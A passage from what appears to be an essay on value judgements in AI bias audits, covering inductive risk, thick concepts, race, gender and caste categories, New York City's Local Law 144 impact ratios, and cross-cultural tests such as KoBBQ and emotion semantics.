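The other main reply rejects Ludwig's first step. If nature has its own divisions, the right categories follow them, and using any others is a mistake. Ludwig concedes that his argument fails against someone who believes there is exactly one correct account of species, race or intelligence. But few philosophers hold this view about anything outside the fundamental sciences.

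The intuition behind the reply is reasonable. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, notes that even if many ways of sorting things are equally valid, classification isn't supposed to be "anything goes". One popular theory is that good categories pick out properties that reliably occur together. Ludwig points out that this still leaves a choice. Organisms that interbreed share a cluster of properties, and so do organisms that fill the same ecological role, but the two groupings only partly overlap.

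A more moderate realist might accept several good classification schemes and still want researchers to choose among them on epistemic grounds alone. Muhammad Ali Khalidi takes this position in a passage quoted in *How Non-Epistemic Values Can Be Epistemically Beneficial in Scientific Classification*, where he advises researchers not to let other interests deflect them. Brigandt, in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about ‘natural kinds’*, objects to the label "natural kinds" because it hides the role of human interests and the fact that many kinds result from social processes for which people are responsible.

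Race shows why Khalidi's advice would be hard to follow in an audit. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that most human genetic variation lies within populations such as Africans or Asians, not between them. Many scientists rejected race as a biological category on these grounds. An auditor who dropped race from the list for that reason would make a serious mistake, because people who discriminate respond to how society classifies others, not to their genes. A realist can answer that the relevant category is race as a social group, which is also real. But that category is relevant because the purpose of the audit is to detect discrimination.

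Categories are still not mere conventions, as Ludwig points out. The choice between "snow", "Schnee" and "neige" is a convention because each word works equally well, but categories differ in how much they help people explain and predict, and only research can show which ones help. For example, a doctor who used "Caucasian" to decide whom to test for haemochromatosis, an inherited disease, would test many people at low risk, because the mutations are common among people of Irish and Norwegian descent and much rarer among Italians. A doctor who used race to look for sickle-cell anaemia would miss children of southern European ancestry.

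An auditor's categories can fail in the same way. If a model penalises people for their accents but the auditor sorts them by skin colour, the audit may find little bias, and the categories were a bad choice by the audit's own standards. So an auditor has to show, partly with empirical evidence, that the categories suit the audit's purpose, and can't defend them just by saying that all lists are value-laden.

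### How much evidence is enough

Even if everyone agreed on the categories, an auditor would still have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to report a finding. No evidence is conclusive, so the auditor risks raising a false alarm or missing a real problem. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk. In Douglas's best-known example, which Elliott describes, scientists must judge whether a chemical causes cancer. The public may lose a useful product if they wrongly call it dangerous, and people may die if they wrongly call it safe. Douglas argues that scientists should demand more evidence before accepting whichever conclusion would do more harm if false.

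Dressel models such decisions as an ideal scientist's attempt to maximise expected utility. A simplified version works for an audit. Let $p$ be the probability, given the evidence, that a model discriminates. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of clearing a model that discriminates and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ the cost of warning about one that doesn't. Issuing a warning has the lower expected cost when $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ is greater than $(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}}$, which is to say when

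$$p > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing discrimination is as bad as raising a false alarm, the auditor should warn when discrimination is more likely than not. If missing it is nine times as bad, the auditor should warn once the probability passes 10%. Evidence determines that probability, but it can't determine how bad each mistake would be.

Brown argues that auditors cannot avoid value judgements by reporting $p$ and letting a regulator or client choose the threshold. The estimate of $p$ is itself uncertain, so somebody has to decide when it is good enough to report. The auditor has also made many earlier decisions that affect which errors are likely, such as how to handle records that lack gender. Auditors could hedge everything, but that would make the report less useful to the people who have to act on it. Brown accepts that hedging or deferring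 is sometimes best, but argues that deciding how much to hedge is also a value judgement.

How far this argument undermines the ideal is still disputed. Dressel concludes that a perfect scientist would not be forced to use moral values in a way that refutes the ideal, but sometimes should use them. The argument also applies only when the evidence leaves real uncertainty, the scientist cannot avoid the decision, and the outcome matters outside science. An audit that determines whether a hiring tool goes on sale would usually meet all three conditions.

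With only 12 Asian women among the applicants in the New York example, an auditor must choose whether to report a disparity, call it merely indicative, or merge the group into a larger one, which might hide the gap. The 0.80 mark sets how large a gap should cause concern, but not how sure the auditor must be that the gap is real. An auditor therefore needs to set a standard of evidence in advance and state who would be harmed by each kind of mistake.

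Inductive risk doesn't justify an auditor in treating values as evidence. Lewens gives the example of a scientist asked whether a stretch of coast will collapse within five years. The harm of moving residents needlessly is a reason to want good evidence before predicting a collapse, but it doesn't make a collapse any less likely. Similarly, the harm of discrimination can lower the threshold for a warning but can't raise $p$.

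Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, goes further, arguing that weighing these risks doesn't threaten objectivity because it raises the standards that science already sets and never lowers them. This is less reassuring for an audit that must end in a pass or a fail than for a scientist who can withhold judgement, because demanding stronger proof of bias means clearing more models on weak evidence. Such an audit needs a third result, "not enough evidence to tell", and a rule against advertising it as a pass.

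### Concepts that describe and judge at once

Many words on audit lists, such as "cruel", "toxic" and "manipulative", describe what a reply contains and also imply that something is wrong with it. Philosophers call the concepts these words express thick. Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025), in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*, use Elizabeth Anderson's definition, in which facts guide when a thick concept applies, applying it supports conclusions about what is good or bad, and people's interests and values determine what the things it covers have in common. For example, flattery, threats and false deadlines look quite different, but they all count as manipulation because they get round a person's judgement. That shared feature matters only to someone who thinks people should be able to use their own judgement.

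Some philosophers infer that nobody can test a claim containing a thick concept without relying on the values in it. Elliott's example is a study of whether friendships increase well-being, which has to assume some view of what it is to live well. Risjord and colleagues think that philosophers who draw this inference confuse defining a concept with finding out where it applies.

Their case is "hypersegregation", a term that the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton introduced in 1989. Everyday talk of segregation was ambiguous, so Massey and Denton first compared 20 existing measures and found that they fell into five groups, each capturing a different spatial pattern. One pattern is unevenness, which they measured with an index of dissimilarity:

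$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \frac{x_i}{X} - \frac{y_i}{Y} \right|$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the minority and white populations of district $i$, and $X$ and $Y$ are their totals for the metropolitan area. Suppose a city has two districts, and 80% of its Black residents but 30% of its white residents live in the northern one. Then $D$ is half of $0.5 + 0.5$, or 0.5. A group is hypersegregated if it scores at least 0.6 on four of the five measures.

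Massey and Denton openly relied on values when they defined segregation. They counted living near the city centre as a form of segregation partly because minorities there had the oldest and worst housing, and they singled out the combination of patterns because it does more harm than each pattern alone. But someone who sees nothing wrong with segregation would still calculate 0.5 from the same census. Risjord and colleagues conclude that researchers can and should test such claims impartially.

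An auditor can use this approach for a word like "manipulative". The auditor uses values to decide which kinds of reply the definition covers, says so, and then applies the definition the same way to every model, including one the auditor likes. The approach works less well when the measurement also requires judgement. Computing $D$ takes only a census and arithmetic, but many audits measure toxicity or pity by asking people to label replies, and each label may depend on the labeller's own sense of what is offensive. The low agreement about pity among DisaBench's annotators suggests that a written definition doesn't prevent this.

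An auditor could try to avoid thick concepts by counting swear words instead of measuring toxicity. The count would be easy to reproduce, but it would miss polite insults and flag friendly jokes that contain swearing. Elliott argues more generally that giving up value-laden concepts would make it much harder to study the things people care about. The use of a thick concept is therefore no reason to dismiss a finding as opinion, but a reader who doesn't share the values in the definition may accept the numbers without agreeing that the concept's name fits what was measured.

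### Whose values may enter

Under the value-free ideal, no one had to ask whose values should count inside research, because experts would settle the facts and the public and its representatives would separately settle the values. Hicks (2023), in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, argues that this arrangement defeats itself. When assessing risks, scientists and policymakers managed to appear neutral by pretending that all thought about consequences could wait for the political stage. If experts have to consider consequences in their own work, somebody's values have to guide them.

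The best argument for letting experts use their own values is that they can't escape responsibility for what they do. As Brown sets it out, following Douglas, scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, including thinking about the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes. Weighing those consequences takes moral values, so scientists may use such values in their reasoning. Letting experts do this is also practical, because an audit involves hundreds of small decisions about names, prompts and missing records, and no citizens' panel could make them all. Douglas adds in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that giving up the value-free ideal would let scientists discuss such judgements more openly.

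But experts' values may not be typical. In a master's thesis, Gost summarises two wrongs that the philosopher Anna Alexandrova describes in research on well-being: "value inattention", when researchers fail to notice their own value judgements, and "value imposition", when they then apply those judgements to everyone else. Elliott describes how companies can also shift the body of evidence without biasing anyone's reasoning, by funding researchers whose methods already tend to favour the company. A developer could similarly hire auditors whose usual list of concepts leaves out its model's weak points.

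The argument for using the public's values is democratic. In *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, Thoma (2023) argues that social science which guides policy faces a democratic challenge that philosophers have underestimated. Menon and Stegenga describe one response, which is that if values must influence such research, they should be representative democratic values and not those of a few scientists. On one reading, this response preserves a version of the value-free ideal. In *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, Elliott discusses philosophers who think the ideal excludes only scientists' own idiosyncratic values. On their view, a scientist could rely on stakeholders' values without violating the ideal.

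Some philosophers put deliberation first because public opinion may be a poor guide without it. In Philip Kitcher's ideal of "well-ordered science", research priorities match what representatives of different points of view would choose after learning the relevant facts and listening to one another. The participants who ranked biases for Alexander and colleagues answered alone. The stereotypes in some of their answers are a reason to doubt polling as a way of setting an audit's priorities, but the same participants might have chosen differently after hearing from the people the cases described. Even after deliberation, a majority could decide that harm to a small group is a low priority.

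People at risk have a claim because they are the ones harmed when an audit misses something, and they may know things that others don't. Early research on domestic violence drew mainly on the experience of white middle-class households. According to work that Ludwig cites, its definitions reflected the outlook of white women, and stereotypes led people to treat some violence against Black women as normal. Definitions that assumed the attacker and victim were of different genders also made it harder to study same-sex couples. Bringing in other people's values made this research more accurate. Although Menon and Stegenga defend value freedom, they report a general argument of this kind from the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that a wider range of values helps to counteract the biases of a narrow group. *Democratising Measurement* argues that value-laden concepts such as well-being call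 for coproduction, in which researchers design a measure together with the people it concerns. Its case study involved the anti-poverty charity Turn2us.

People with a stake in an audit's result might design the audit to produce it. Developers have a stake too, so this is a reason to restrict how anyone's values enter, not to exclude one group. Anderson proposes in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* that values are illegitimate when they drive an inquiry to a predetermined conclusion. Under this criterion, disabled people may insist that an audit test for pity, and a developer may insist that it test for unhelpful refusals, but neither may choose test cases that allow only one result.

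The arguments for the three groups are strongest for different decisions. People at risk have the best claim to say which harms belong on the list and how to define them. When an audit determines what a whole society may use, the public should decide how to weigh false alarms against missed harms, since everyone lives with the result. Experts will make most of the remaining decisions because nobody else is there when they come up, and they can at least record those decisions. One weakness of this division is that someone has to identify the people at risk before inviting them, and, as in Barcelona, those people may not know they are at risk until an audit counts them.

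## Choosing categories of race and gender

An auditor comparing how a model treats different groups must first choose the groups and decide how to tell who belongs to each. People can report their own race, someone else can classify them, or software can estimate it from their names and addresses. Sometimes skin tone or ancestry matters more than race. For gender, the auditor must decide whether to use two categories or more. The auditor can then compare groups by one trait at a time or combine traits, so that Black women, for example, form their own group.

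Auditors often use whatever categories of race and gender the records contain. In the best-known case in research on algorithmic fairness, ProPublica journalists reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a program that predicts which defendants will reoffend, gave high risk scores to Black and white defendants at different rates. The racial labels came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, asked one of the journalists how the office had assigned the labels, and he did not know. Police may ask people their race, copy it from other records or judge it by appearance, and one person's recorded race can change within a single jurisdiction.

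### Several ways to measure race

Hanna and colleagues describe race as a social relation and object to treating it as a fixed attribute of a person. Institutions and individuals sort people into races and treat them differently as a result, so the categories depend on who is sorting and why. US census interviewers judged people's race until 1960, when the census began asking people to identify their own. In 1977 a federal directive set five standard groups. A revision in 1997 separated Pacific Islanders from Asians, made "Hispanic" an ethnicity instead of a race, and let people choose more than one race. Each of these rule changes could alter a person's recorded race.

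The paper adapts a table by the sociologist Wendy Roth, which separates the things that people may mean by someone's race:

| Measure | How a researcher obtains it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | People describe themselves in their own words | Political attitudes, social networks |
| Self-classification | People choose from a fixed list | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race, from appearance | An observer classifies people on sight | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
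| Observed race, from interaction | An observer also takes in speech, accent or surname | Discrimination in work and housing |
| Reflected race | People report what race others take them for | Discrimination as people perceive it |
| Phenotype | Someone rates skin colour, hair or facial features | Discrimination, gaps in health care and criminal justice |

These measures can classify the same person differently. Self-identification can also shift with a person's circumstances. In surveys that Hanna and colleagues cite, people who rose in social position were more likely to change their self-described race to a lighter one, and people who lost a job or went to prison sometimes changed theirs to a darker one. So a category that an auditor treats as a cause of inequality may partly result from it.

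Ancestry is missing from the table because geneticists and sociologists have criticised calling it race. Ancestry can be relevant to a medical model, but a hiring tool usually has no information about it beyond what a name or a language suggests.

### Matching the measure to the system

The right measure depends on what the system can detect and what the audit is meant to find. A résumé-screening model receives an applicant's name, schools and languages, but not their face. An auditor can test whether such signals affect the model's output by submitting the same résumé under different names. Roy and colleagues used this method, which corresponds to observed race from interaction.

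An auditor who wants to know whether Black applicants get fewer interviews needs applicants' own classification of their race, or something close to it. Many applicants' names don't indicate their race, and a model can disadvantage them through their postcode or school even if names don't affect its output. Such a model could pass a test based on names and still produce a large gap in interviews.

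Some scholars think that swapping names can't measure the effect of race. They argue that race shapes so much of a person's life that it makes no sense to imagine two people who differ only in race. This is a good reason to describe the result narrowly, as the effect of changing a name. The test is still useful, because a model that scores the same résumé lower under a different name has made a mistake on any view of what race is.

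For systems that process images, skin tone may be the better choice. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used it to test commercial programs that classify faces by gender, because they considered racial labels too unstable. Hanna and colleagues welcome this approach but warn against equating skin tone with race. People with the same skin tone can be treated quite differently once others hear their accent or learn their surname. They also urge caution about sorting people by facial measurements, because scientific racism once relied on the same practice.

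Inferring race with software is tempting when the records don't contain it, but the errors tend to hide disparities. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70, and the two groups are equally large. The auditor's software mislabels a random 20% of each group as belonging to the other. The selection rates that the auditor sees are then

$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 35\% = 47\%$$

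for the applicants labelled white and

$$0.8 \times 35\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 38\%$$

for those labelled Black. The ratio rises to 0.81, above the usual warning mark of 0.80, although the tool hasn't changed. Errors that aren't random could distort the ratio in either direction.

### What auditors usually choose

*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 academic audits of online platforms such as search engines and social media. Of these, 46 looked at group attributes. Gender appeared in 38 of them, 32 of which treated it as binary. Twelve looked at gender and no other group attribute, so they could not have found a problem specific to, say, older women.

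Race appeared in 17 audits. Five of these used two categories, either white and Black or white and non-white, and most of the others used three to five. Eleven of the 17 covered only the United States. One audit in the review used a scale of skin tones.

Comparing two groups can be the right design for a narrow question, such as whether an advertisement for engineering jobs reaches fewer women than men. But using only two categories can hide a gap, as it would have for non-binary candidates in Barcelona.

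Urman and colleagues reviewed only academic work on public platforms, and added each group attribute to their coding scheme as they came across it. They ended up with gender, race, age, nationality, religion, sexuality, socio-economic background and appearance, but not disability. The review doesn't show what commercial auditors check, and many of them work from a list set by law, as in New York.

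### Where New York City's categories come from

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. Under a rule that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023, the auditor must compare the categories that employers report on a federal form called the EEO-1. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, designs that form. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the EEOC has required companies with at least 100 employees to fill in the form every year since 1966. Employers count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity in each of ten types of job.

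The city therefore took a list made for counting a workforce and used it to test software. This is practical because large employers already sort people this way, and because readers can compare tools when every audit uses the same groups.

The city's examples divide people into men and women, and into seven racial or ethnic categories that closely follow the 1997 federal standard. Anyone who is Hispanic goes into the Hispanic category alone. A Black Hispanic woman therefore doesn't count as Black, and her treatment doesn't affect the ratio for Black applicants.

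The EEO-1 form has no category for non-binary people. Until 2025, employers could mention non-binary employees in the form's comment field, but the EEOC removed that option to comply with an executive order, according to DCI Consulting's *When Will the 2026 EEO-1 Filing Portal Open?* (2026). An auditor who follows the form would presumably have to count a non-binary applicant as "unknown".

The form also omits several traits that US law protects, including religion, age and disability. A tool that rejected every applicant over 60 could pass an audit under Local Law 144. The city's requirements are a minimum, so auditors may add categories. The city's rule took effect in May 2023 and had not been amended as of November 2025.

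### The city's worked example

New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* includes an invented audit of a tool that screens résumés. It covers 2,571 applicants. The rule requires separate calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. The lowest impact ratio in each set is as follows:

| Comparison | Least selected group | Most selected group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
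| Sex | Women, 555 of 1,181 | Men, 667 of 1,390 | 0.979 |
| Race and ethnicity | Black applicants, 170 of 390 | White applicants, 412 of 797 | 0.84 |
| Both combined | Native American or Alaska Native women, 7 of 17 | White men, 215 of 412 | 0.789 |

The last ratio is

$$\frac{7/17}{215/412} = \frac{0.412}{0.522} = 0.789$$

An auditor who looked at sex and race only separately would find no ratio below 0.80. Combining them reveals one, but many of the academic audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed could not have done this. However, combining more traits quickly makes the groups too small to study. Two sexes and seven racial categories give 14 groups. Adding three age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability would give 84, with an average of about 31 of these applicants in each.

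The example's tables are also inconsistent. The table for race and ethnicity lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, for a ratio of 0.97. In the combined table, Hispanic men and women add up to only 395 applicants and 172 selections, which would make the ratio 0.84, about the same as for Black applicants. The example is invented, but an error of this size in a real audit would hide a disparity.

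### What the four-fifths rule can show

The 0.80 mark comes from the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning disadvantage to a group whether or not anyone intended it, if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers.

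Both exceptions matter in the city's example. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, making eight of 17, the ratio would be about 0.90; with one fewer, it would be 0.68. With so few people, the data are consistent with a long-run selection rate for Native American women anywhere from roughly 22% to 64%, a range that includes the 52% rate for white men. If the tool favoured neither group, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

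The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, above the 0.80 mark, but the evidence of a real difference is much stronger. It comes from 1,187 people, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. An auditor who relied only on the 0.80 mark would report the weaker finding and miss this one.

The rule also has the weakness of comparing only selection rates. If a tool selects 95% of one group and 77% of another, the ratio is 0.81, yet the tool rejects people in the second group more than four times as often.

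New York City's rule uses the calculation from the guidelines but, unlike them, sets no passing ratio. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains that Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on a poor result, although laws against discrimination still apply.

### People the ratios leave out

After hearing comments on its draft, the city added a provision that lets an auditor omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 17 Native American women make up 0.7% of the applicants in the example. Native Americans and Alaska Natives of both sexes make up 1.6%, so the auditor could omit their ratio from the table for race and ethnicity as well. The audit would then include no ratio for Native Americans, and its lowest ratio would be 0.81, for Black men.

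Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want New York City to drop this provision. They work for Eticas, a company that sells software for these audits. They reproduce city census figures in which six of the 14 combined groups each make up less than 2% of the population, and argue that the law therefore leaves out some of the people it was supposed to protect.

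Their criticism is partly right. The provision is optional, and an auditor who uses it must justify leaving out the ratio and still publish the group's size and selection rate. Anyone could calculate the missing ratio by dividing the published selection rate for Native American women (41.2%) by the rate for white men (52.2%). The omission mostly affects people who read only the headline ratios, but that probably includes most job applicants.

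There is also a statistical reason to leave out a ratio that one decision can move from 0.79 to 0.90. Publishing the ratio with its margin of error would be more informative, as would combining data until the group is large enough. The city allows an audit to use records from several employers, but Native American and Alaska Native women are only 0.11% of the city's population. If applicants resembled the population, an auditor would need records on more than 15,000 applicants to include even 17 such women.

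Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also recommend limiting the data to the past 12 months and to hiring relevant to New York. That would make the results more relevant to the tool's current use, but it would also shrink the small groups, which is a problem because they propose including all of them.

The example leaves out another 250 people because their sex, race or ethnicity is unknown. The rule requires the auditor to report how many such people there are, but not how many of them the tool selected. Leaving them out hardly affects the comparison of men and women. Even if all 250 were women whom the tool had rejected, the ratio would fall only to 0.81. The effect could be much larger for small groups. If ten of the 250 were Native American women whom the tool had rejected, that group's ratio would fall from 0.79 to 0.50.

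The city doesn't let auditors reduce this number by inferring people's race or sex. That avoids errors of inference, but makes an audit's reliability depend on how many applicants are willing to answer. Auditors could at least publish the selection rate for the unknown group, since a rate very different from everyone else's could suggest that the missing answers affect the audit's results.

Readers can check any of this only if employers publish the figures, and the city has been slow to notice when employers don't comply with the law. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential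 problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, which misrouted 75% of them. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

### Whether to record race and gender at all

Some critics would prefer that nobody recorded these categories, partly because recording them can entrench them. A form with seven boxes makes seven groups look like facts of nature, especially once institutions have sorted people into the boxes and published the differences. Hanna and colleagues describe how this happens in health research, where researchers who use race without asking what it stands for may treat it as the cause of a disease and overlook the social conditions that produce the difference between groups.

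Records can also hurt the people in them. From 1790, US law used racial categories to restrict citizenship, allowing only free white immigrants to naturalise. People who remember such uses may not want to answer. A recent plan to add a citizenship question to the US census raised fears that fewer Latino residents would take part.

In July 2026, the EEOC's Republican majority voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the EEO-1 and related reports. The EEOC (2026) argues that requiring employers to sort their staff by race and sex every year, when nobody has accused them of anything, conflicts with the principle that employment should be colour-blind. It estimates that the reports cost employers almost $275 million a year. In a passage that the law firm Ogletree quotes, the agency calls the form's racial classifications "largely arbitrary". According to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting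 and Recordkeeping Requirements*, the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, also argued that an imbalance in the figures may lead employers to discriminate to correct it, and that balanced figures may give employers false comfort.

The main reply is that nobody can show a disparity between groups without records of who belongs to each one. The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, argues that without the data, discrimination will be harder to identify and the agency will find it easier to choose targets for political reasons. Lucas points out that the EEOC could still demand records when it investigates a complaint. But someone has to complain first, and rejected applicants, like those in Barcelona, rarely know how a tool treats their group as a whole.

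For audits, I think this reply wins, though it doesn't dispose of every objection.

An auditor can compare outcomes by race and gender after a tool has made its decisions, without showing anyone's race or gender to the tool or the recruiters. Even if a category has arbitrary origins, it still matters because people who discriminate use it. Lucas is right that balanced figures can mislead, but auditors can address that with a further test. Her worry that employers will adjust their decisions to improve the figures is harder to answer, and an auditor should look for signs of such adjustments.

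Hanna and colleagues want researchers to measure race, though they take seriously the risk that doing so will harden racial categories. They reject a proposal by Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes to replace official racial categories with groups that an algorithm derives from patterns of segregation. They argue that groups that fit housing might not fit policing or employment, and that people would read the new groups as races anyway. They ask researchers to explain where their categories come from, justify using them and, where possible, collect more than one measure. An auditor can also store people's answers separately from their applications and make answering voluntary, though this would leave more people in the unknown group.

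Abolishing the EEO-1 would make it unclear which groups an auditor must compare in New York City, where the audit categories are those that employers must report on the form. The city could prevent this by writing the categories into its own rule, and it could add age, disability and a third gender category at the same time. Hiring audits would not lose the data they use, because the form counts employees, not applicants, and DirectEmployers (2026) notes that the proposal leaves record-keeping under the 1978 guidelines unchanged.

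## Choosing concepts that differ between cultures

An auditor in Delhi who used New York City's categories would compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by caste. Adding caste would fix that, but other differences between societies are harder to address. An emotion word may have no exact equivalent in another language, so translating the list can change what the audit checks for. People in two countries may also apply the same word, such as "offensive", to different things, in which case results from identical lists mean different things.

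### Caste

Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups that still leads to discrimination, especially in India. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues point out in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that research on bias in language models has focused on identities that matter in the Global North, such as race and gender.

Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, tested for caste alongside five other traits. They started from BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, a widely used American test. A typical BBQ question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them is forgetful, without giving enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". Vedula and colleagues replaced the group labels with characteristics. One person might wear a janeu, for example, the sacred thread of Brahmin men. If a model gives $n$ answers, of which $n_s$ fit the stereotype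 and $n_a$ go against it, its bias score amounts to

$$b = \frac{n_s - n_a}{n}$$

Scores range from 0, for a model that always answers "unknown", to 1, for a model that always follows the stereotype. Eight models with publicly available weights averaged 0.60 for caste, 0.43 for wealth and poverty, 0.30 for age, 0.15 for region and 0.11 for religion. Gender had the lowest scores, though a few models exceeded 0.30. Among commercial models, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 for caste and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15. Showing the open models five worked examples brought the scores for most traits close to zero but lowered the caste score only to 0.23.

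An audit limited to gender would therefore have checked the trait on which these models did best. They may have done best on gender partly because roughly half of all research on bias in language technology concerns it, and developers can fix only what somebody has measured. The caste problem was fairly easy to find, since three of the models scored between 0.39 and 0.48 even when the questions named the castes outright.

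Roy and colleagues, who used names to signal caste and tested other models on another task, found little or no caste bias. The choice of signal may explain part of the difference. Vedula and colleagues consider names unreliable because people read them differently. Sameer, for instance, suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. Surnames can still affect what a model writes. In the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), Gemini described a successful entrepreneur called Sunita Kamble as a Dalit woman (a member of the castes at the bottom of the hierarchy) who made sustainable packaging and created opportunities for marginalised women. With the surname Sharma, the entrepreneur ran a health-technology company backed by venture capital. A test that counted positive descriptions would miss this difference because both women succeed.

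The caste scores in *ImplicitBBQ* rest on cues that only ten annotators in India checked. One cue, the janeu (a Hindu sacred thread), suggests a person's religion as well as their caste. The researchers kept a cue only if annotators largely agreed on what it signalled, and 60 of 140 cues passed. No race cues passed, so the finished test covers caste but not race.

### A bias test rebuilt for Korea

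*KoBBQ* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) adapts all of BBQ for South Korea. BBQ consists of templates, which are short scenarios with blanks for two groups. Four of the researchers, all native Koreans, decided which templates suited Korean society, and the team wrote new ones based on research articles, statistics and news reports. The team then surveyed 100 people per question to check whether the stereotypes exist in Korea and which groups they are about.

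| What happened to the template | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred after careful translation | 107 | Older people can't use technology (Walmart becomes E-Mart, a Korean chain) |
| Altered to fit other groups | 42 | Illegal immigration, which the American version links to Hispanic people |
| Dropped | 48 | Americans are obsessed with guns |
| Added | 119 | People from Chungcheong Province are sluggish |

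The finished test has 268 templates, and 60% of them are new or altered. All 20 templates on disability and all 25 on gender identity needed only translation, but none of those on race, ethnicity and nationality could be used with translation alone. The researchers merged race with nationality because Koreans don't distinguish them sharply. Of the new templates, 80 belong to four categories that BBQ lacks: region of origin within Korea, family structure, political orientation and educational background.

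Some stereotypes exist in both the United States and Korea but apply to opposite groups. BBQ links drug use to poor people, while Koreans associate it with the rich. If an auditor translated the American question word for word, a model that had learned the Korean stereotype would get a lower bias score because its answers would contradict the American stereotype.

Jin and colleagues also tested the models on a machine translation of BBQ for comparison. When the transferred questions contained enough information to answer, GPT-4 got 95% right in the careful version and 86% in the machine translation. When they didn't, GPT-3.5's bias score was 0.18 in the careful version and 0.12 in the machine translation. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, perhaps because a model that only partly understands a question is less likely to apply a stereotype to it. These models date from 2023,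 so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the comparison shows that a poor translation can make a model look fairer than it is. On questions without enough information, the models were most biased on the templates that the researchers had written for Korea, which no translation of BBQ would have included.

### A few universal emotions, or many local ones

Auditors also look for emotions, both in what a model writes and in its activations. Whether they can translate a list of emotions depends partly on what emotions are. On one view, which goes back to Darwin, a few primary emotions, such as anger and sadness, evolved in mammalian brains. Languages then have different names for the same emotions, and auditors can translate the list with a good dictionary. Constructionists hold that anger has no brain structure of its own. They think people feel basic bodily changes and learn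 from their society how to interpret them, so different societies may have different emotions.

Experiments have not settled whether emotions are universal, partly because their results depend on the method. People in remote parts of Papua New Guinea matched posed faces to emotional situations about as well as North Americans did. But studies tend to find universal emotions when participants must choose from a fixed set of answers, and more variation when participants can answer more freely. An auditor's list of concepts is also a fixed set of answers, so it could make cultures seem to agree more than they do.

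*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) used existing records of 2,474 languages instead of recruiting participants. The researchers looked for colexification, where a language uses one word for two concepts. Persian, for example, has one word for grief and regret, and a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one word for grief and anxiety. For each of 20 language families, they built a network of 24 emotion concepts. The more languages used the same word for two concepts, the stronger the link between them. The researchers then divided each network into clusters and compared the clusters between families.

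To compare two families, take every pair of concepts and ask whether the families treat it alike, either by putting both concepts in one cluster or by separating them. If $R$ is the share of pairs on which they agree and $E$ is the share expected by chance, the adjusted Rand index is

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - E}{1 - E}$$

Identical clusters score 1 and chance agreement scores 0. The average was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for words for colours, which researchers have long used as a comparison. Among only the pairs of language families that agreed more than chance would predict, the averages were 0.22 and 0.41. Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic ones. Language families located near each other agreed more, as one would expect if people pick up emotion concepts from their neighbours and ancestors.

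Across the families, though, an emotion's valence (how pleasant it is) and activation (how strongly it arouses the body) predicted the clusters far better than four other properties, including dominance and certainty. There were exceptions, such as the Austronesian languages that use one word for both pity and love.

This result supports the constructionists, who predicted both the variation and the shared dimensions. It doesn't show that people feel different things, since someone who uses one word for grief and regret may still know which one they feel. Brain imaging also supports the constructionists. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) cites an analysis of hundreds of imaging studies that found no consistent brain region for each emotion. The analysis's lead author, Kristen Lindquist, also worked on the language study, so the two findings are not fully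 independent.

The evidence suggests that ratings of pleasantness and intensity will translate better than named emotions. But an audit may need to distinguish between fear, rage and desperation, which are all unpleasant and intense.

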